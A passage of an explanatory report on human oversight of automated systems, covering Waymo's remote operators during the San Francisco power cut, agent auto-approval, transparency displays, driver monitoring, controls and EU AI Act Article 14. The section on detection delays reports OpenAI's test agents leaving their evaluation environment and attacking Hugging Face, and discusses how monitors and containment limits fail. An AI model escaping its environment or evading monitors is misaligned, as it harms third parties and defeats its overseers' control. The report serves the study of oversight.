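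In February 2026, about 70 of these operators were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per operator, although not every vehicle is on the road at once. Seventy operators on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides in that time, so the operators have at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average.

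Outsiders can't tell from these figures how much spare capacity Waymo has, because they don't know how often its cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that he asked seven companies for that number and none would give it. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says only that a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that most questions resolve themselves before the answer arrives. An average over all hours reveals little about response times in the worst hour, when the operators matter most.

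Companies differ in what they let remote operators do and in what a vehicle does if no operator responds. Tesla's operators may drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph but had never used it outside training. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, lets operators give only advice (Aurora, 2026). If nobody responds, its lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

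A fast answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent an operator in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the operator answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The investigation is unfinished, so it is not yet clear whether the operator misread the picture, looked too briefly or saw something misleading. The car would have done better without help, and its software did not reject the wrong answer.

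### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, however, a car sends an operator a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for a reply.

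According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, traffic signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable problems with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above usual and answers slowed, so some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually continued by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the others, which fits the 63 manual retrievals that the county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported after a city hearing. SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but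 it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road.

A small overload can cause a backlog like this. Suppose ten operators each answer three requests a minute, and cars send 36 requests a minute instead of the 30 the operators can handle. After 20 minutes, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request has to wait four minutes. The backlog then grows more slowly because waiting cars send no new requests, but by then those cars are blocking the streets.

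Pooling operators gives little protection when many cars need help for the same reason. It works on ordinary days because cars usually run into trouble independently, so the busy moments even out across the fleet. In a power cut, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem in the same hour. Staffing based on average demand will therefore seem more than adequate until an event like this occurs.

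The operators needed to understand the fleet as well as each car. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could require releasing particular cars first. An operator who answers one car's request for help and moves on to an unrelated car would not see which cars were blocking others.

If a waiting car would have followed an operator's answer, it was not in an "out of control state" in the ISO/IEC sense. Waiting is sensible for one unsure car at a junction, but it became dangerous because so many cars did it at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argued that companies should have to provide backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wanted proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Both spoke to Reuters,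 whose article appears in NDTV's *Are Driverless Taxis Really The Future?* (2025). An earthquake would be a harder test because it could also damage the operators' communication links.

### Agents that act faster than people can read

Unlike a waiting taxi, an AI agent may not give the operator time to look. An agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in steps, such as running commands and editing files. The user can require it to ask before each step, which puts her in the loop. She can also approve some or all steps in advance (auto-approval) and interrupt if she sees a problem, which puts her on the loop.

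If an agent prepares a step in 3 seconds and the user needs 15 seconds to read it, the fan-out is 3/15 + 1 = 1.2. She therefore has time for one agent, which spends five-sixths of its time waiting for her. If she auto-approves everything and tries to read along, she reads 40 of the 200 steps the agent takes in ten minutes. Most users will therefore be tempted to auto-approve or to approve without reading.

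Figures on how often users approve or interrupt an agent's steps are easy to misread. If one step in 100 is harmful, a user who checks every step perfectly approves 99% of them, and a user who never reads them approves 100%. The rates are nearly the same, but only the first user stops the harmful steps. Rare interruptions may mean that the agent works well or that nobody is watching. A user who auto-approves steps but interrupts often may be supervising more closely than one who clicks "yes" every few seconds.

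A better test would be to plant harmful steps in otherwise normal work and count how many the user stops before they take effect, as Durso and colleagues did with planted errors in air traffic control. Recording the time spent on each approval would also help, because a user who approves a 200-line change after two seconds has not read it.

### How long it took to notice an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal cybersecurity evaluation left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The dates in the table come mainly from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

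| Date in July 2026 | Who noticed or did what |
|---|---|
| 11 | The agents attack Hugging Face, which detects the attack and ends it two days after detecting it |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI contacts the company about it |
| 19 | OpenAI identifies an intrusion in its own systems, links it to its evaluations and starts revoking credentials |
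| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke credentials it has found, learns that they are already revoked, and realises that both companies are investigating the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI publishes a statement |

The victim stopped the attack, and OpenAI recognised its own agents' part in it nine days after the attack began. OpenAI could presumably have shut down the evaluation at any time, had it known it needed to. After the agents stopped, it took weeks to establish what they had done. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) was still checking its understanding of their actions with outside advisers, and it published its technical report on 26 August.

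The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis the same day. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent 10 seconds on each would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to look through them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore covers what the agents did but not the following week, when OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

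OpenAI (2026) states in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement after the event, and a flag would have helped only if a person or a program had then stopped the agents. OpenAI also announces more monitoring and alerting, automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents.

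### Four ways to keep up

Automatic monitors can read everything, and the human's role depends on what happens after an alert. If the monitor only sends alerts, the operator still decides what to do while the system runs, but false alarms may take up most of her time. Suppose agents take a million steps a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful steps and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The operator gets about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. Checking them at two minutes each takes about 34 hours, so four people working eight hours each could not finish them in a day.

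If the monitor blocks the step itself, it can be fast enough, but the decision about what to block then moves to the people who chose its rules and threshold. Humans keep more control if the monitor immediately pauses a suspicious step and a person decides whether it may continue. This works only where a pause is harmless, so it suits an agent about to delete files better than a car in a junction.

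Limits set in advance, such as a spending cap or a network that an agent cannot leave, move almost all control to the design stage. They work at any speed and do not need anyone's attention. But the designer has to foresee what the system might do, and there may be nobody watching if a limit fails. The test environment that OpenAI's agents left was such a limit. Designers should add an alarm that tells a person when a system has crossed a limit or keeps trying to.

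Waymo's response to the power cut also moves some decisions to the design stage. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context so that they send operators fewer requests. That seems reasonable after thousands of successful crossings, and it frees operators for harder cases. It also removes a human check at some junctions, so Waymo relies more on its software to handle them correctly. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can act before a backlog builds up.

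Slowing a system down preserves human control during operation if the person uses the extra time to check what it is doing. Reviewing work in batches can achieve the same in less time. For example, an agent might work on a copy of a program for an hour, and a developer would then review the finished changes before they go live. If the agent took 200 steps, reading each one for 15 seconds would take 50 minutes, while reading the result might take 10. Actions that take effect outside the copy, such as sending an email or making a payment, need separate approval because the review comes too late to stop them. Reviewers are also more likely to skim very large batches.

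The most direct way to preserve control during operation is to give each person fewer systems to supervise. In the earlier example, halving the number of taxis from ten to five cut the average wait from two minutes to about half a minute. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule, according to the Human Progress commentary *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. Under a fixed ratio, however, a company that hires enough people for a citywide emergency will leave them with little to do on most days, and people are poor at staying alert when little happens. Having fewer systems per person also does not solve the problem of speed, because a user with a single fast agent still cannot read everything it does.

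A company can instead limit the number of systems to what its operators can handle. The robotaxi company Zoox told Senator Markey that it tracks how busy its operators are and makes fewer vehicles available when necessary. Waymo similarly suspended its service, but only after answers had been slow for almost an hour. It could have acted earlier if it had set a threshold in advance, such as accepting no new rides once the average wait exceeds 30 seconds.

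Operators of a large fleet have to make some real-time decisions for all the vehicles at once, because nobody can make them one car at a time. A fleet-wide command needs as much care as the stop command in a single car. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. Ordering every car to stop where it was would have made the streets even more crowded.

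## Displays, alerts and controls that help operators

Even an operator supervising a manageable number of systems can miss a fault, misread it, or find that the only available command makes things worse. An alert helps an operator who is looking elsewhere, and a better display helps one who has noticed a problem but doesn't understand it. Neither helps much unless the operator also has a suitable control and the skill to use it.

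### Showing what a system is doing and why

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) adapted Endsley's three levels to help designers decide what a display should show. They define transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The table applies their SAT model to the taxi behind the blind bend.

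| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's state, goal and proposed action | Stopped in lane; proposes to move to the shoulder |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | One sensor has failed; the others show the shoulder as clear |
| 3 | The expected outcome, with its uncertainty | Lane clear in 10 seconds; 80% likely to succeed |

Information about a system's reasoning is most useful when the operator knows something the system does not. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives an example from the researcher Joseph Lyons, in which a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensor readings. An operator who knows how the robot does this, and learns that the ground sensors have been compromised, can take over before the robot goes to the wrong place.

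A display does not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

They also do not expect transparency to always increase trust. If a display reveals that a system is unreliable, the operator should trust it less. Operators should accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones, and a tester has to count both because an operator who accepts everything will get a perfect score on the correct suggestions.

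### An experiment with a fallible planner

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants gave orders to several kinds of unmanned vehicle through a computer interface. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan.

Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, each block with a different level of transparency. In each block the agent was wrong three times, because of outside information such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports. Someone who always accepted the agent's first choice would have been right in five of the eight missions (62.5%).

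Participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found the interface more usable at higher levels of transparency. Their workload did not rise, either by their own ratings or by objective measures, and they took no longer to respond. Earlier research had found similar benefits but also higher workload and slower responses.

The same people worked at every level, so differences between people cannot explain the improvement. But the agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, which gave users frequent reasons to check it. If a system failed only once in a thousand missions, its users might stop reading the explanations. Operators could also catch these errors by comparing a plan with other information. If a sensor fails without anyone knowing, an explanation that relies on its readings will still look sound.

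The increase in trust is harder to interpret. The agent was equally unreliable in all three blocks, yet people trusted it more when they saw more of its reasoning. They may have trusted it too little at first, and since their decisions improved, the extra trust did no visible harm. But a detailed explanation can make a system seem more reliable than it is. To test for this, researchers could show people wrong recommendations with and without a plausible explanation and compare how often they accept them.

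### When more information stops helping

Bhaskara reviewed five studies of this kind for Australia's defence research organisation, including the one by Mercado and colleagues.

| What researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Performance | Showing the agent's reasoning generally helped, but in some studies further information made performance worse |
| Response time and self-rated workload | No apparent effect |
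| Situation awareness | One study measured it. Reasoning and predicted outcomes improved it, but not when the display also showed uncertainty |
| Trust | It rose only with uncertainty information in one study, and with reasoning but not uncertainty in another |
| Usability ratings | Uncertainty information raised them in one study and lowered them in another |

Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, even though the model is named after it. The results support showing operators the system's main reason for an action, but not every available detail. The evidence on showing uncertainty is mixed. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also found that uncertainty information did not increase trust further, but that greater transparency did not necessarily increase workload.

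Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, who developed the model, are more positive. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2018), they conclude from their own review that it remains an effective tool for shared understanding and well-calibrated trust. Both conclusions could be right if the model lists the information an operator might need but is a poor guide to how much of it to show at once.

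The way a display presents information can reduce the operator's load. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which the size and opacity of each vehicle's icon represent its capabilities and the time it needs to reach the target, so the operator can compare vehicles without reading a table. Another option is to show the proposed action and the main reason for it by default, with further details on request. This keeps the screen clear, but operators under time pressure may not open the details, so anything that could change an urgent decision belongs on the main display.

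### Designs that people like and designs that work

The transparency experiments measured both what operators did and what they thought, which can differ. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) used a focus group, brief "flash" tests and an experiment to evaluate an interface for managing unmanned vehicles. When the interface showed uncertainty, people seemed to find it less usable, but they performed better and relied more on its key parts. A designer who had only asked for opinions might have removed a useful feature.

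Much of the newer work on overseeing AI asks people what they need, which is a sensible first step but doesn't test performance. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with experts in computer science and psychology. The participants first checked an AI system's grading of student answers, with 20 minutes for two exercises of 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what had helped or frustrated them and built paper models of a better interface.

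Many tried to check every answer, and they found this both ineffective and frustrating. The discussions produced four needs:

- a clear understanding of their role and tasks
- insight into the AI's abilities and decisions
- a meaningful contribution to the work
- exchange with colleagues and with the AI

Faas and colleagues derived twelve design considerations by combining these with a theory of what makes work motivating. Motivation matters because an overseer who finds the work pointless will probably do it badly.

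Some of the approaches that participants liked could leave errors undetected. They liked concentrating on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, but there is no reason to expect the AI's worst errors to be among those. They also liked checking borderline cases, which makes the grading fairer but would miss answers that the AI wrongly gave full marks. Testing the proposed interfaces with planted grading errors would show which works best.

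### Alerts that operators still believe

A display helps only an operator who looks at it, so most systems also have alerts. Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways of trusting an alert. "Compliance" means acting when the alert sounds, and "reliance" means taking no precautions while it is silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, while missed problems should weaken reliance. An operator who has had many false alarms but no misses may therefore ignore the alert when it sounds and still expect it to catch every problem.

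If only one alarm in 20 is real, an operator who ignores them all will be right 95% of the time, and experience will reinforce the habit. Raising the alarm's threshold reduces false alarms but usually causes more misses, so the right setting depends on how harmful each kind of error is. A designer can also use two stages, with a quiet signal for a possible problem and a loud one for a probable problem. This works only if operators still have time to act after the loud one.

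Drivers can often switch off a system that annoys them. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), commissioned by the international motoring federation FIA, includes a survey of 13,374 drivers. About 31% switched off lane-keeping assistance, compared with 13% for adaptive cruise control. Respondents' reasons for switching off lane keeping included unpleasant interventions (54%), a lack of reliability (33%) and unpleasant warnings (28%).

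Those figures measure opinions and reported habits, not safety. Motoring clubs distributed the questionnaire online, and more than nine in ten responses came from Germany, Austria and Denmark, so the respondents do not represent European drivers in general. Even so, the figures show a problem for designers. A more sensitive system may prevent more accidents in a test, where the driver cannot turn it off, but fewer on the road if drivers turn it off.

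Saghafian and colleagues also warn against overcautious alerts, and recommend that manufacturers standardise alerts so that drivers don't have to learn new signals when they change cars. They cite research suggesting that vibration can direct attention better than sounds or lights in a partly automated vehicle.

An alert's duration and content matter as well as its frequency and loudness. The stall warning on Air France 447 could fall silent while the aircraft was still stalled, and the alerts on the 737 MAX flights did not indicate which system was pushing the nose down. An alert should continue until the danger has passed and, where possible, direct the operator to the cause.

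### Checking that the driver is paying attention

Some systems monitor the operator as well as the process. UN Regulation No. 171 applies to driver control assistance systems, the regulatory name for Level 2 features. According to MdynamiX, it requires these systems to monitor the driver's hands, gaze or head position continuously and to warn the driver when they disengage. Manufacturers must also explain the system's limits clearly to users.

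Euro NCAP's *Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives manufacturers an incentive to keep drivers engaged. The car-safety programme awards up to 100 points each for vehicle assistance, driver engagement and safety backup, then adds the lower of the first two scores to the third. A car that scores 90 for assistance, 60 for engagement and 80 for backup gets a total of 140, which earns the grade "Good". Better steering assistance would not raise this total, but an engagement score of 90 would raise it to 170, or "Very Good".

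The engagement score has four equal parts: consumer information, display of the system's status, driver monitoring, and cooperation when the driver steers. Under consumer information, a manufacturer earns 10 points for a system name that includes "assist" but none for one that includes "auto" or "pilot", because a name can give drivers a wrong mental model of the system before they start the car.

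For monitoring, Euro NCAP distinguishes a single long look away from repeated short glances, which can add up to a serious loss of awareness, and gives phone use its own points. It also tests whether the monitor detects drivers who move only their eyes and not their head. A car can respond in several steps:

1. When the monitor classifies the driver as distracted, the car gives a visual warning together with a sound or vibration.
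2. The car may also intervene, by changing how cruise control or lane centring works in a way that the manufacturer has shown to improve safety.
3. After repeated distraction, provisionally three times within 30 minutes, the car can lock the driver out of the assisted mode for the rest of the journey.
4. If the driver becomes unresponsive, the car keeps steering and comes to a controlled stop or slows to a crawl.

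Most of the points are for the earlier steps. A car that warns of every tested kind of distraction but never intervenes gets 15 of the 20 points for distraction, and adding the lock-out brings it to 19. That weighting makes sense if warnings work, but the laboratory checks only whether the car detects distraction and responds in time. Studies with drivers are needed to find out whether ordinary drivers then look up and understand the traffic.

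To reduce unnecessary warnings, manufacturers may let drivers look away longer when conditions are simple. A 3-second limit can rise to 4.5 seconds, which at 130 km/h increases the distance travelled in that time from about 108 metres to 163. The car must keep the stricter limit in at least one kind of situation where the driver's attention is critical. This is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on the car correctly detecting when the road ahead is simple.

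The lock-out addresses another risk, that drivers will pay less attention because they expect the car to rescue them. But it also takes steering assistance away from a driver who has just been distracted several times. This could make the rest of the trip more dangerous, unless having to steer holds the driver's attention. A trial that compared lane departures before and after a lock-out would help settle the question.

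Euro NCAP gives no points for hand detection to cars that measure only the turning force on the steering wheel. This measurement can miss a hand that rests lightly on the wheel, and a weight attached to the rim can register as a hand. A touch sensor gives better evidence of a hand, and a camera gives better evidence of where the driver is looking, but neither measures what the driver understands. In the German test of Tesla's Autopilot, drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and three of 20 still hit the target.

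A car could monitor drivers' actions for signs of understanding. In that test, many manual drivers slowed down as soon as the obstacle came into view. A monitor could check whether the driver of an assisted car responds similarly when a hazard appears, and warn earlier if not. But the monitor would have to detect the hazard first, so it could not help with hazards that the system misses.

### Stopping, overriding and handing over

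Once the operator knows what is wrong, she needs a control that fits the situation. The table compares five options.

| Control | How it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The operator ends the movement or process | The stopped state may be dangerous |
| Override | The operator's input takes priority over the system's | The operator has to fight the system, or doesn't know whether it will resume |
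| Gradual handover | Control passes to the operator in stages | For a time, it is unclear who is doing what |
| Shared control | The operator and the system act together continuously | The operator relies on help that the system isn't giving |
| Automatic fallback | The system goes to a safe state without the operator | The system may not detect that it needs to |

A stop is the simplest control, but stopping is safe only if the system can stay where it is. A car that stops in a motorway lane, for example, becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly (7 m/s²) needs about 147 metres to stop. If she is following another car at a two-second gap, or about 72 metres, and that car swerves around the stationary one at the last moment, she will see the obstacle too late to stop.

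Stopping a process can create new problems. A chemical reactor may need cooling after a shutdown, and a patient may depend on the drug that a pump delivers. If an operator stops an AI agent while it is moving records between two databases, some records may end up in both and others in neither. Designers should therefore consider what state each kind of stop leaves the system in and, where necessary, provide more than one kind. A pause could let the agent finish or undo its current operation, while an emergency stop would halt it immediately, for cases where continuing is more dangerous than leaving the work half-finished.

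An override lets the operator correct the system without ending its help. To measure the effort this takes, one Euro NCAP test has a machine turn the steering wheel as a driver would to avoid a pothole, once with the steering assistance on and once with it off. The car gets full marks for steering effort if the turn with assistance on takes at most 2.5 newton metres of torque, or at most a third more torque than with it off. It gets none if the turn takes more than 2.5 newton metres and more than twice the unassisted torque.

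The assistance also has to continue throughout the small correction, because people may avoid correcting a system if every correction switches it off, as braking did in the Autopilot study. If the driver changes lanes completely, the assistance must give way and then resume in the new lane. But an override that needs too little force could respond to an accidental nudge, and assistance that resumes by itself can surprise a driver who thought she had taken over. The car therefore has to show clearly what it is still doing. Euro NCAP awards points for a noticeable sound or vibration whenever the car reduces its assistance on its own.

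With shared control, the driver of an assisted car always does part of the steering, which probably keeps her more involved than watching would. This becomes dangerous if she gradually does less because the car seems to steer well enough without her. Lane centring that required the driver to do some of the steering might prevent this, though it would also remove some of the comfort people buy it for.

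A gradual handover suits a driver who has been doing something else. After she takes the wheel, a Level 3 car could keep steering gently while she looks around and reduce its help over several seconds. It would need a way to switch over at once in an emergency. Even a slow handover might end too soon. Saghafian and colleagues cite an estimate that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over.

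Automatic fallback is the only one of these controls that works when the operator is asleep or unconscious. Euro NCAP gives up to 10 points for a controlled stop or a slow crawl after the driver becomes unresponsive, and another 5 for cars that first change lanes towards the slowest lane or the emergency lane. Stopping there is safer, but changing lanes without a responsive driver adds risk and requires sensors that can detect traffic approaching from behind. If the fault that triggered the fallback has also damaged those sensors, stopping in the current lane may be better.

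### Practice for rare failures

Operators also have to learn how a system fails. In the MdynamiX survey, 58% of drivers had taught themselves to use their assistance systems without instructions, and only 38% had received an introduction from the dealer. Drivers who felt very familiar with lane keeping rated their satisfaction with it at 3.49 out of 5, compared with 1.80 for those who did not feel familiar with it. Training may increase satisfaction, but people who like a system may also put more effort into learning it.

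Experience alone does not seem to teach drivers the limits of driver assistance systems. MdynamiX cites a survey by DeGuzman and Donmez in which owners of cars with these systems understood the limits no better than other people, and both groups tended to overestimate what the systems could do. Owners have little chance to discover the limits of a system that works on nearly every trip. MdynamiX proposes a standard briefing for buyers, with general theory, an explanation of the particular car and a test drive. The test drive would be more useful if it included a safe demonstration of a limit, such as a soft obstacle that the car fails to detect.

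Professional operators can practise responding to failures in drills. An operator who sees a real failure once in six years would, with monthly drills, practise about 70 times for each real one. The drills should vary and come without warning, because if a valve always sticks on the first Monday of the month, operators learn to recognise the drill instead of the fault. Drills should also include the misleading alerts that would accompany the real fault. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS left these alerts out.

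An organisation can plant known errors among the AI outputs that people review. If a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs a day and one contains a serious error, planting nine more would give her ten errors to find. She could get immediate feedback on each planted error, and careful checking would more often turn up an error. The organisation has to make sure that planted errors never take effect and that reviewers do not learn to recognise them by their style.

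Drills are too short to preserve every skill. Saghafian and colleagues report that experienced operators are better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies when several alarms sound at once. Much of that experience comes from ordinary work, which supports having regular periods of manual operation.

These periods can have a downside. In an invented example, software raises the share of patients in whom a doctor finds a growth from 25% to 30%. She switches it off for one patient in ten to keep up her skills, because without this practice her unaided rate would fall to 20%. The practice helps her find more growths overall only if the software is unavailable for more than about one examination in eleven.

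A doctor who can find growths on her own is also more likely to notice the ones the software misses, a benefit the calculation leaves out. In some jobs, people can keep up this skill while still using the software. A radiologist can record her own reading of a scan before the software shows its result, and then compare the two. This takes longer than starting from the software's answer, but she practises on every scan and sees where she and the software disagree.

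## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act will legally require some support for the people who oversee high-risk systems, though measures such as having radiologists record their own reading before they see the software's remain a hospital's choice. Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do and mainly binds the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

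### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. The European Commission's online copy of the consolidated text labels passages that the Omnibus amended, and *Article 14* has no such label.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

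Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The paragraph emphasises risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. On a plain reading, a provider therefore cannot make up for an inaccurate system by having someone oversee it.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to put in place. Suppose software recommends which job applicants a company should invite to interview. The provider might build in a screen that hides the recommendation until the recruiter has formed her own view, and might also tell deployers to give her at least two minutes per application.

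Paragraph 4 lists the abilities that the provider has to make possible.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and detect anomalies | Awareness: a correct mental model and cues that reveal a fault |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Awareness: knowing one's own habits, with time to check |
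| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Awareness: understanding what a score or label means |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Controllability, and the authority to use it |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar | Controllability: a working control point and a safe state within reach |

In Endsley's terms, the list covers perception and comprehension but not projection. It does not expressly require a display that helps the overseer foresee what the system will do next. This omission hardly matters for recruitment software but could matter a great deal for a system that controls a water supply.

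Point (b) is weaker than it may look. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. People can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. The doctors in the diagnosis trial described earlier had all taken a course on using AI but still failed to filter out many of the planted errors.

The interpretation tools that point (c) mentions can also mislead. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on oversight, describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for written cases. The clinicians chose significantly less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation.

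Points (d) and (e) depend on what the system has already done. A company can withdraw a rejection letter, but by then the applicant may have taken another job. Article 14 does not define a "safe state", although ISO/IEC TS 8200 offers a definition. Halting recruitment software leaves applications waiting, which is harmless for a day but not if the vacancy closes in the meantime. The whole list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that its system needs less oversight.

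Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

The word "separately" is as important as the number of people. Suppose each reviewer confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1% of false matches. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answers and repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the figure rises to 5%.

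### What the deployer has to do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer of a high-risk system has to:

- use the system as the provider's instructions direct
- assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions
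- keep the system's logs, normally for at least six months
- inform workers before using such a system at their workplace
- tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them

The last of these duties helps applicants who would otherwise never learn that software had assessed them, but they still have to find out whether the software was wrong.

The Omnibus weakened a more general duty on training. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now have to support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* keeps the stricter wording on overseers of high-risk systems.

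Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many cases an overseer handles or how quickly. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. Laux and Ruschemeier call the division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. The provider has to make overseers aware of the bias, but the deployer sets the targets and staffing levels that make it more or less likely. Deployers must also give overseers "necessary support", which could mean enough time for each case, but a deployer could take it to mean only a manual and a telephone number.

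### When the duties start, and for which products

The starting date depends on why a system counts as high-risk.

| Type of system | Example | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III | Software that ranks job applicants | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product under Annex I, Section A | AI in a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
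| Safety component of a product under Annex I, Section B | AI in a car, an aircraft or an industrial machine | No | Depends on sector law |

According to law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2028 date applies specifically to Section A products. The Omnibus delayed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months and those for Section A products by a year.

Section B covers civil aviation, road vehicles, railways and marine equipment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex I*. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus added machinery because applying the machinery rules and the AI Act together could have led to overlaps. The manufacturer of a factory robot with a stop button will now have to look to machinery law, even though the robot may seem a natural case for Article 14.

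The recitals of the Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), state that the sector laws will in due course include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which cover human oversight among other things. Until then, rules such as the UN regulations on lane keeping and driver assistance matter more to a car manufacturer. The Commission can also limit individual AI Act requirements for Section A products where the product's own law protects people equally well, so a medical device might also have a different oversight rule.

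Most of the evidence on operators comes from cockpits, cars and control rooms, but Article 14 will apply first to people such as recruiters and loan officers. Recruiters rarely have to act within seconds. They are more likely to stop checking the software's output after it has been right for a while, so research on automation bias is more relevant to them than research on takeover times.

Article 14 applies to AI agents that are classified as high-risk, and acting quickly or without supervision does not by itself make an agent high-risk. For the uses in Annex III, the classification depends on a system's intended purpose, function and context, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally fall under the high-risk rules, but one that edits program code may not, even if nobody can read its steps in time.

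### The draft standard on oversight

The Act leaves technical detail to European standards. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Delays to these standards were one reason for the Omnibus.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body published it on 7 August 2026 and set 7 October as the deadline for comments, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its table of contents, also from DIN, includes several topics that Article 14 leaves open:

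- the "reaction timeframe"
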